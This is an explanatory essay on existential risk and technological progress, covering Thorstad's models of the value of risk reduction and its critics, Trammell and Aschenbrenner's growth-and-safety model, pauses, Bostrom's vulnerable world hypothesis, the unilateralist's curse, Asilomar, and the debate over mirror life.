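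States don't always last as long as the technologies they create. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and dissolved in 1991, leaving nuclear weapons in four new countries. Three of them gave theirs up within about five years, so in that case control of the weapons outlasted the state that had set it up. The Future of Humanity Institute, which did much of the early research on existential risk, lasted from 2005 to 2024. Some institutions have lasted far longer, such as the University of Bologna, which is more than nine centuries old, and the Catholic Church, which is about twenty centuries old. But these are famous survivors, and they have changed their rules many times. At a risk of 1% per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average, about five times as long as the Church has.

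No single institution has to last if each can hand its work to a successor, but a gap between them could be very dangerous. Suppose a safety regime keeps the risk at 0.01% per century for ten centuries, then collapses and takes a century to rebuild, during which the risk is 10%. If this cycle repeats, the risk averages about 0.9% per century, and 99% of it comes from the gaps. *What is existential security* allows for occasional increases in risk as long as the overall trend is downward. The gaps would therefore have to become rarer, shorter or less dangerous over time.

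A regime that never collapsed could itself become dangerous. Ord counts an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form, as an existential catastrophe. Policing every laboratory for a thousand years would require broad powers of inspection and some way to stop later governments from abolishing the system. If a tyrant took it over, the same powers would make the tyrant hard to remove. Suppose the regime reduces the risk of an existential accident from 1% to 0.1% per century, but has a 1% chance per century of turning into a permanent tyranny. The total risk is then about 1.1% per century, slightly more than before. Dividing control among many countries would make a takeover harder, but would also give each country more room to neglect the rules.

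### Thorstad's challenge

People who worry about existential risk often say that reducing it has astronomical value because so many future lives are at stake. Thorstad shows that a higher risk often weakens this argument, though it might seem to strengthen it.

His simple model, which he takes from Ord, assumes that every century has the same value v and the same risk r, and that every existential catastrophe is extinction. The chance of surviving to the end of century i is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

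V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival brings the value of this century and of everything after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or simply v/r. The benefit is therefore

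fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk leaves more to remove, but the future saved is proportionally shorter. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and even removing it completely is worth only one century.

Thorstad then looks for assumptions that would restore the astronomical value. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the nth century is worth n times as much as this one, the benefit is fv/r. This is larger, but it falls as the risk rises. People might also be able to lower the risk in every future century at once. With a risk of 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut would be worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut would be worth 45 centuries.

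A time of perils can produce much larger numbers. Let the risk be r for N centuries and then fall to a low level q for good. The benefit of cutting this century's risk by f becomes

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q

The first part is never more than one century. The second part is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of the safe future, and it can be very large if N and q are both small. The table gives the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut in this century's risk when r is 20%.

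| Risk per century after the danger | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend a lot on getting through the weekend. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

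Thorstad thinks the arguments for a short period of danger followed by a very safe future are inconclusive, including the argument that people will buy more safety as they grow richer. But his calculations are about the value of reducing risk and don't show that the risk will stay high. The simple model assumes a constant risk to see what would follow.

### Replies to Thorstad

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that the time of perils doesn't have to be probable to matter. Even a 1% chance that the stakes are extremely high makes them high on average, so it isn't enough to call the arguments inconclusive. Suppose the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a million per century. If this were certain, a 10% cut in today's risk would be worth about 16,000 centuries. If it had a 1% chance of being true, the cut would still be worth about 160. Thorstad has granted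 that even a one in a million chance of a strong version would often be enough to make reducing risk astronomically valuable. The future would have to be safer or grow faster than in this example, where such a small chance adds less than a fiftieth of a century.

In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post from December 2025, Thorstad answers that nobody has justified the 1%. In the strong version, the risk is now 10 to 20% per century, will become ten thousand or a hundred thousand times smaller within a few centuries, and will stay there without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. He compares this to a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and notes that people can invent endless scenarios like these, most of which must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true.

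Yetter-Chappell responds that the carol scenario is far less credible than the time of perils, and that Thorstad's published paper never argued that the time of perils had a negligible probability. An earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), called it only "probably false". The claims that Thorstad lists also support one another. For instance, running out of new technologies to invent could both lower the risk and keep it low.

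Yetter-Chappell's argument needs some care with averages. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% per century forever or one in a million per century forever. In the simple model, a 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century in either case. Multiplying that 10% by the average risk, about 10%, and the average value of survival, about 500,000 centuries, would wrongly give 5,000 centuries. This combines the danger of one possible world with the long future of the other, but only a world that is dangerous now and safe later has both.

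Other defenders of the time of perils point out that permanently high risk needs an argument too. Our species has lasted about 3,000 centuries, which would have been practically impossible if the risk had always been 20% per century. If the risk is that high now, it must have risen recently, and it can either stay high or fall again. Anyone who accepts the rise has already accepted most of what is surprising about the time of perils, and has no obvious reason to assume by default that the risk will stay high.

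Thorstad partly answers this by arguing that technology caused the rise in risk and that future technology will probably be far more powerful. If large changes in risk are rare, risk is also more likely to stay at its present level than to fall back. But anyone who expects risk to rise or stay constant is still predicting which technologies people will invent and how well they will control them. Someone who woke up twenty centuries from now and found humanity alive would have good reason to think the risk had not stayed at 20%.

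## The case that faster progress lowers the total risk

If humanity can survive only by reaching a safer period, getting there sooner might help. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner model this idea mathematically in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), which builds on a first version Aschenbrenner wrote in 2019. They argue that people who want humanity to last should usually welcome faster technological progress, even when it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

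### Time spent in danger

The simplest form of the model assumes that the hazard rate, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. The chance of surviving until some date is then

S = e^(−X)

where X is the cumulative risk up to that date. This is the earlier formula for changing risks, with very short periods in place of centuries. Each level of technology adds to X according to how dangerous it is and how long humanity stays there:

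X = sum over all technology levels of (hazard at that level × years spent there)

Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year for the next 50 years, then 0.3% a year for 100 years, and practically zero after that. The total hazard X is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, so humanity has a 70% chance of survival. If progress is twice as fast, each stage takes half as long and the chance rises to 84%. If progress stops in the first stage, the hazard stays at 0.1% a year permanently. Humanity then has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000, even though it never enters the more dangerous stage.

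Faster progress could improve humanity's chance of survival and still look like a mistake to the people living through it. If they jumped straight to the second stage, their yearly risk would triple, but humanity's chance of survival would rise from 70% to 74%, because it had to go through the second stage anyway and would avoid 50 years of risk in the first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about returning the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century were replayed enough times, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

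If no safe stage exists, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast progress is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that in this model faster progress either raises the chance of surviving forever or doesn't change it.

It can still affect how long humanity lasts, as they acknowledge. Suppose the hazard today is 0.01% a year and any later technology would permanently raise it to 1%. Humanity would last 10,000 years on average if it stopped now, but only about 100 years after developing such a technology. So someone who is unsure whether a safe stage exists could lose a great deal by hurrying.

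The idea of passing through a dangerous stage is also slightly misleading, because people rarely give up technologies they have learned to make. The model allows for this, since A stands for all technology combined, but it means the hazard falls only if later inventions, such as better vaccines, protect people from the older dangers as well as the new ones.

### Why richer societies might buy safety

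Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect a safe stage. Pollution often rises as a country industrialises and falls once people are rich enough to pay for clean air. Economists call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve, and existential risk might follow it too.

In this version of the model, A is the most that people could consume, and x is the share of it that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky technologies. The hazard rate is

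δ = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant. In their main illustration α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard, and halving the share consumed cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount as before, x halves and the hazard ends up at half its old level. This works only if β is greater than α. Otherwise people could not lower the risk without becoming poorer and poorer.

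An imaginary planner decides how much to give up, and keeps going until the next 1% of consumption is worth as much as the safety it would buy. Getting richer pushes the planner towards safety in two ways, because a rich society misses the 1% less and has more to lose. Once the planner has started to make sacrifices, the hazard rate is

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β × V)

where C is consumption and V is the value the planner puts on humanity's future. The number γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and if it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

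When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so V levels off and the hazard falls as consumption grows. At a γ of 1.5, the hazard eventually halves each time consumption quadruples. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, too slowly for the cumulative risk to be finite. When γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. Humanity therefore has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. But economists estimate γ from ordinary choices, such as how much people work, while the model covers societies many times richer than any that have existed.

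According to a forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, he thought an earlier version of the model was the best argument for the time of perils, but objected that it assumed consumption drives the risk, when technology seems to drive the most worrying dangers. The 2024 version makes the hazard depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

### What the model predicts

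In their illustration, technology grows by 2% a year and the planner discounts the future at the same rate. They start in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and choose the other numbers so that the hazard today is about 0.1% a year, as in the Stern Review. The hazard rises until about 2050, peaks at a little under 0.2% a year, and then declines. Under these assumptions, humanity has about a 65% chance, from today, of never causing its own destruction.

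In the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve, and about nine-tenths of the total risk comes after the peak. By 2250, people in the model are giving up more than 90% of what they could consume for the sake of safety, although they still get a little richer every year. For comparison, Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real sacrifice, since regulations also reduce consumption, but the real sacrifice would have to be enormously larger for the world to be anywhere near the model's later path.

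They then suppose that technology leaps forward by ten years today. This removes ten years of risk, during which the hazard would have risen from 0.1% to about 0.12% a year, so X falls by

0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1)/0.02 ≈ 0.011

The chance of survival rises by a factor of e^0.011, or about 1.011, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to the original 65%. Reducing the hazard in every future year by a tenth would add nearly 3 points, about four times as much.

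Slowing down permanently has a much larger effect, because the amount people will pay for safety keeps rising only if growth is fast enough. With the same numbers, if technology grew as the fourth power of time instead of exponentially, a catastrophe would be certain in the long run, even though technology would still become 16 times more advanced each time the elapsed time doubled. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the power is greater than five.

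Expecting faster growth can also make people safer before the growth arrives. If the planner learns that growth will speed up, the future becomes more valuable and worth more sacrifice today. In this model, a permanent jump in technology makes people richer and has about the same effect on policy as a proportional cut in the planner's discount rate, which would make the planner care more about the future.

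### When each experiment is a gamble

The argument so far covers state risk, from keeping a technology, but accidents from experiments are mostly transition risk, from first trying one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress, g:

δ = c × g^ζ

Here c covers everything else, including how dangerous the technology is and how much people spend on safety. The exponent ζ (zeta) describes how steeply the yearly risk rises with speed. Since a given amount of progress takes less time at a higher speed, the total risk it brings is proportional to g^ζ/g, or g^(ζ−1). The table shows how risk changes when speed doubles and nobody changes their precautions.

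| ζ | Risk per year | Total risk for the same progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | unchanged | halved |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 0.7 times as high |
| 1 | doubled | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | 1.4 times as high |
| 2 | 4 times as high | doubled |

Faster progress therefore lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, has no effect if ζ equals 1, and raises the risk if ζ is above 1. If scientists run 100 independent experiments that each have a one in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the total risk is about 1% whether they take one year or ten, so ζ is 1. ζ would be higher if haste made each experiment more dangerous, for instance because researchers started the second before they understood the result of the first, or because laboratories hired people faster than they could train them. Haste seems quite likely to add danger when experiments produce unexpected results.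 The bomb designers at Bikini learned from Castle Bravo how their new fuel behaved, and they would have learned it too late if they had detonated every bomb of that design on the same day.

The economist Charles Jones used the case where ζ is 1 in his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, in which each advance in technology carries the same small chance of killing everyone. The total risk therefore depends on the number of advances, not on how quickly they are made. If each doubling of technology carries a 1% risk, ten doublings carry a risk of 9.6% at any speed, while a society that stops after five faces 4.9%. Jones found that if γ is above 1, it is best to stop at some level of technology. Bostrom follows the same logic when he compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn, some of which might be fatal.

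Slowing down may not reduce transition risk, and may even increase it if ζ is below 1, but stopping always removes the transition risk of every experiment that people would otherwise have run.

A good planner would respond to faster progress by spending more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that speeding up briefly then lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below

1 + β/(γ − 1)

which is 5 with the values of β and γ in their illustration. They warn against relying on this result. It assumes that one safety measure can protect against every experiment under way at the time, as testing wastewater for new diseases might. It doesn't hold for filters and protective suits, which every laboratory has to buy for itself. The higher limit also applies only once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption. In their illustration that happens around 2050, and until then the limit is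 still 1.

### The safest speed

The paper's 2024 abstract concluded that speeding up all technology together usually lowers the risk of catastrophe. In a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) instead look for the growth rate that minimizes this risk. They conclude that this rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below it, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

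2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, quotes a passage from the new version on why the safest speed may have an upper limit. If ζ is above 1, faster growth lowers state risk but raises transition risk, and the best speed balances the two. Suppose ζ is 2, the state risk is 0.1% a year, and the transition risk at today's speed is 0.4% a year. Progress that takes ten years at today's speed then carries a total risk of 5%. At half the speed it takes 20 years, but the transition risk drops to 0.1% a year, so the total is 4%. At a quarter of the speed the total is back to 5%, and at a tenth it is over 10%.

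In this calculation, the safest speed is above zero as long as there is any state risk, but it may be far below today's. If the state risk were only 0.001% a year, the safest speed would be a twentieth of the present one. Whether slower progress is safer depends on the size of the two risks and on ζ, and there is little evidence about any of these for new kinds of experiment. 2PM therefore goes too far in concluding from the paper that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions".

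### How much risk growth is worth

Even where faster growth adds to the risk, people might decide the benefits are worth it. Jones studied this choice in a 2024 paper on AI, which he thought might either bring extraordinary growth or end humanity. According to *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, he found that people with a typical aversion to risk should be very cautious about advancing AI for economic gain alone, and that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction.

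The ceiling on well-being explains why. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that people today value a year of life at about four times what they consume in a year. If so, the largest one-off extinction risk worth accepting for unlimited consumption is 1/(1 + 4(γ − 1)), or 33% if γ is 1.5, 20% if it is 2, and 11% if it is 3. The acceptable risk is lower if the reward is smaller. If γ is 1, well-being has no ceiling, and a large enough reward could justify almost any risk.

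Jones made an exception for AI that helps people live longer. People might accept more risk in that case, because the gain and the loss would both be in years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this further. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and since they will all die anyway, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk, because those generations could still be born, and perhaps live just as long, if the technology came later.

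In the forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Damon Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish people who want to survive should be willing to accept even larger risks. Better safety techniques might then fail to reduce the risk, since they could persuade such people to deploy AGI sooner.

### If only the danger speeds up

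Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result assumes that every technology speeds up by the same proportion. In their example of what can happen otherwise, dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while separate safety improvements reduce the risk in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². The hazard is the product of the two, so it changes as (1 + t)^(k−2). Speeding up the dangerous technology raises k without speeding up the safety improvements.

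The table measures t in centuries and sets the hazard at 10% per century at the start.

| Growth of dangerous technology, k | Survival after 100 centuries | Forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 0 |

With k at 0.5, the cumulative risk is 0.2. Once k reaches 1, the cumulative risk is infinite and humanity has no chance of surviving forever. Safety improves at the same rate in all three rows, but in the last row that rate is too slow to keep up with the danger.

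Governments and funders can often influence one technology at a time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower the risk from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also suggests that a few years' head start for safety technology could be quite valuable. The case for faster growth is therefore compatible with strict rules for particular experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they aren't arguing against regulation, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from severe regulation arriving sooner.

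### If governments choose badly

The planner in the model is also much wiser than any real government. It may be impatient, but it always knows how large the risk is and chooses exactly as much safety as the whole world would want. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy is far from this ideal, and accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result. But they think the failure would have to be severe and long-lasting.

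Rivalry between states could cause such a failure. A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a forum thread about the first draft of the model, quotes Shulman's objection that fear of rivals drives countries to develop dangerous technology however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner also warn in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that the risk might never start to fall if countries fail to coordinate.

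The model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose governments count only a twentieth of the value of humanity's survival, as a country with 5% of the world's population might if it thought only of its own people. In the illustration, they would start making sacrifices about a century later than if they counted all of it, when the hazard had reached about 1.5% a year. Humanity's chance of survival would fall from 65% to a few percent. Growth would still make these governments more careful over time, but most of the damage would come before they were careful enough.

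### If safety takes time

Some safety work takes years however much people spend on it. Doctors have to wait ten years to find out whether an exposure causes illness ten years later. Even the ban on CFCs took about fifteen years. If safety depends on how much time has passed as well as on technology and money, speeding up everything else leaves less time for safety work, as in the example where only the danger speeds up.

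This objection also came up in discussions of the early drafts, particularly about AI. A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites the computer scientist Wei Dai's view that safe general AI is harder to build than unsafe general AI. If he is right, the unsafe kind could arrive first, and researchers would need extra time to finish the safe kind.

Another forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, includes the objection that hurrying through the dangerous period probably stops making sense if the peak risk is high enough. The objection is wrong in the simplest model, where a higher peak is a reason to spend less time near it. But it makes sense if people can wait before the peak and use the time to lower it.

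Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economics paper about AI, gives a formula for when such a wait is worthwhile. Suppose people pause, work on safety, and then continue along the same path at the same speed. A short pause lowers the total risk if

m × X > w

where m is the fraction by which a year of safety work reduces all later risk, X is the cumulative risk still ahead, and w is the yearly risk of standing still. Pausing stops transition risk only while it lasts, since the same experiments still lie ahead. It lowers the total only if people learn enough to make those experiments, or the technologies they lead to, safer.

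In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, X is about 0.43 and w is 0.1% a year, so a year's pause breaks even if it reduces all later risk by about 0.23%. If people learned nothing during a ten-year pause, it would lower the chance of survival from 65% to about 64.4%. If each year of work reduced later risk by 1%, the same pause would raise the chance of survival to about 67%. That increase is roughly three times the gain from leaping ten years ahead.

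The break-even point is low because today's hazard is small compared with the risk still to come. A pause is less useful near the peak hazard, when waiting is more dangerous and less risk remains for the new knowledge to reduce. In Gan's AI scenario, which lasts 18 months at full speed, a pause for ordinary safety research lowers the risk if it comes early but raises it from about month 16.

If computers or other resources build up during a pause, people may also move through the later stages faster than they would have without it. Gan finds that this can lower state risk enough to make an early pause worthwhile even if nobody learns anything. But if ζ is above 1, the faster pace adds transition risk, which could cancel the benefit. A pause in all technology would also slow the growth that is supposed to pay for safety, but pausing only a few dangerous experiments would leave most of that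 growth intact.

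## The case that some experiments should not be run

A pause only delays a dangerous experiment. Some writers think nobody should ever run certain experiments. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

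The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is a world like ours, where states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question. He sets the threshold for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

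### Type-0: a risk that nobody has noticed

Bostrom describes several ways a technology could be a black ball, and most of them depend on what people want. In his "easy nukes" example (Type-1), anyone can set off an atomic bomb with some glass, metal and a battery. Very few people would want to, but among billions there would be enough to destroy hundreds of cities. In Type-2a cases, a few powerful states have strong incentives to do something terrible, such as launching a nuclear attack before their rivals do. In Type-2b cases, a great many people each do a little harm because they benefit from it, as in a far worse version of global warming.

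In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk. Even without bad motives or bad incentives, responsible people can examine the technology in the ordinary way, decide to use it, and devastate civilisation by accident.

Bostrom counts a disaster as Type-0 only if people who cooperated perfectly would still have gone ahead, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Suppose the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1% chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and had known that ten more years of study would settle the question. They would have wanted the whole world to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Germany would get one first. If the atmosphere had then ignited, Bostrom would blame the disaster largely on rivalry and count it as Type-2a. His clearer example of Type-0 is a physics experiment that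 unexpectedly converts the Earth into a different form of matter.

The remedies also differ. A treaty could have given the bomb's designers their ten years, but it can't protect against a danger that none of its signatories suspects.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet where such a danger stays hidden. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide and its sand is made of magnesium grains. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so an intense spark and a little oxygen could set the whole surface alight. The inhabitants would find this absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and after that any of them could start the fire. Nielsen concludes that such dangers depend on accidents of a planet's history as well as on the laws of physics.

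### What relinquishment and global governance would require

Bostrom supports giving up particular lines of research, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make bombs easier to build. More generally, he wants people to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. He opposes giving up technological progress altogether, which would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

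Giving up some experiments only makes sense if people can tell something about a ball before they draw it. Otherwise, nobody would know which experiments to give up. Bostrom therefore adjusts his metaphor by giving the balls different textures, which offer clues to their colour.

Bostrom considers much stronger measures for the other types of black ball. Easy nukes would require police who could intercept almost anyone preparing an attack. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, and software scans for suspicious activity. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Dangerous rivalries between states would require a global authority that could enforce a ban on any country. Bostrom says there are weighty arguments on both sides and doesn't conclude that people should build either system.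 But he warns that a surveillance system would take years to build, while a new discovery might leave only days to respond.

Most of the measures Bostrom describes would do little to prevent accidents. The policing is meant to suppress acts that over 99% of people strongly oppose, whereas the relevant experts would approve of a Type-0 experiment. He says more caution could help in such a case, provided less careful people don't rush in after the first careful ones. His more modest proposals seem better suited to preventing accidents. They include licences for amateur biologists, closer monitoring of some laboratories, and having a few supervised companies make DNA to order instead of selling everyone a machine to make it.

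### Why restraint must be nearly universal

Suppose somebody does find a clue, and ten laboratories each have to decide whether a certain experiment is safe. It is in fact deadly, and each laboratory independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

With 50 laboratories, the overall chance would be 99.5%. To keep it to 10% with only ten laboratories, each would have to be wrong no more than about 1% of the time.

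Bostrom and his fellow philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It can happen even when nobody is selfish or reckless, because the laboratory that acts is the one with the most optimistic estimate, and the most optimistic of many estimates is likely to be too optimistic. A scientist who notices that every other group has declined to run an experiment therefore has reason to doubt their own judgement.

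The same thing can happen with dangerous information. Bostrom mentions that in the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the government. The article's author believed that the secrecy was harmful. Many other people knew such secrets and kept them, but one publication was enough to make them public.

If the ten laboratories agree to proceed only when at least six think the experiment is safe, the chance of a fatal decision falls from 65% to about 0.015%. The chance falls this far only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same calculation, and it has a 10% chance of misleading them, the vote will go wrong 10% of the time.

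The curse can also block useful research. Suppose an experiment is harmless, but each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, and any one of them can veto it. The chance that they block it is again 65%. So the curse is a reason to pool judgements, but isn't by itself a reason to refuse an experiment. The case for caution is that people can later reverse a mistaken veto, but not an existential catastrophe.

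### The case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people can't choose safety in advance and have to discover it by trying things and correcting their mistakes. He used the phrase "trial without error" for a rule that forbids every trial until somebody has proved it harmless, and said such a rule would shut down the process that made modern life so safe.

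Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting particular dangers and preventing them, with resilience, which means building up wealth, skill and knowledge that help people recover from whatever happens. He thought societies should rely mainly on resilience, because most predicted disasters never happen and many real ones are unexpected. Bans also harm people, but their victims are harder to identify than those hurt by a new drug, since nobody can name the people who died because a drug was never invented.

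Simple arithmetic supports Wildavsky. Suppose one proposed experiment in 10,000 would be catastrophic, and reviewers reject 90% of the catastrophic ones and 1% of the harmless ones. They would then reject about 110 harmless experiments for every catastrophe they prevented. If only one in a billion were catastrophic, they would reject about 11 million. But if they reviewed only the few experiments that already showed some sign of danger, and one in 100 of these were catastrophic, they would reject about one harmless experiment for each catastrophe prevented. His argument is therefore much stronger against a general demand for proof of safety than against a short list of forbidden experiments.

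In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues more broadly that nobody can foresee every danger, because some depend on things that nobody has discovered yet. The only general protection is the ability to create new knowledge quickly. Past societies that resisted change died of plagues, famines and invasions that they did not know how to stop. Slowing research for fear of unknown dangers also delays defences against unknown dangers that are coming anyway. Even the knowledge that an experiment is dangerous comes from research. On Nielsen's planet, for example, people could learn only from chemistry that they should not light a fire.

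Wildavsky's argument fails for an existential accident, which would leave nobody to learn from it. Deutsch's is harder to answer, because people can learn from theory and from smaller, safer experiments before they try a dangerous one. But this requires people to hold off on the dangerous experiment until the safer work is finished. What they learn along the way can also be dangerous, as chemistry would be on Nielsen's planet, where it would teach people how to start the fire.

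Liberals have a further objection to the surveillance that Bostrom describes. Governments have killed far more people than laboratory accidents have, and a safety regime would be most likely to turn into a permanent tyranny if it watched everyone. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and adds that such a system could let an intolerant majority impose its views. He also accepts that a system kept in reserve would be dangerous, because a later government could switch it on. Nielsen has come to doubt that science should be completely open forever, but he wants any replacement to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions. The risk of tyranny seems a decisive reason not to watch everyone merely to prevent accidents, when inspecting laboratories would prevent many of the same accidents, but it is a weaker objection to the inspections themselves.

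### Asilomar

Biologists tried restraint in the 1970s, soon after they learned to splice genes from one organism into another. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or joining their DNA to that of tumour viruses. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause an epidemic, possibly of cancer. In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules. As Ornes (2026) describes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the US National Institutes of Health followed in June 1976 with rules that sorted the experiments by risk and matched them to levels of laboratory containment.

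The feared epidemics never came. The authorities relaxed the rules within a few years, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria. Nothing terrible happened under the looser rules either, so the original fears were probably exaggerated. Biologists learned this largely by doing the experiments, which supports Wildavsky's argument. But the pause delayed research only a little. Less than two years passed between the appeal and the American rules, and much of the field was never subject to the pause. If the fears had been correct, that short delay could have prevented an epidemic.

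Asilomar is weaker evidence that scientists could sustain such restraint permanently. The participants knew the pause was temporary and the technology promised enormous benefits, so they had good reason to agree on rules that would let them continue. According to Ornes, the historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and the participants began drafting guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability. *Nuclear Before Trinity* (2026), a blog post, adds that fewer groups could do the work in 1975 than could do comparable work today, which made the unilateralist's curse milder.

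### Mirror life

The current test of restraint is mirror life, meaning bacteria or any other organisms built from reversed molecules. The main fear is that immune systems would fail to recognise it. The immunologist Timothy Hand told Ornes that he was not worried at first, because the body can make antibodies against any shape, but he changed his mind when he realised that the steps that trigger antibody production might fail. In The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, the microbiologist David Relman says it would be as if everyone had severe immune deficiencies towards this one form of life. Adamala and colleagues compare it to an invasive species with few natural predators, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024).

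Some of the same scientists had wanted to make mirror bacteria only a few years earlier. In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and they settled on mirror bacteria. "Everybody thought this was cool", recalls John Glass, a biologist who was there. No immunologist or specialist in infectious disease attended. The foundation gave three million dollars to a project to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026) explains that early enthusiasts had thought mirror organisms would be safe because they would not interact with the rest of life. Critics now fear that much the same lack of interaction could make them dangerous.

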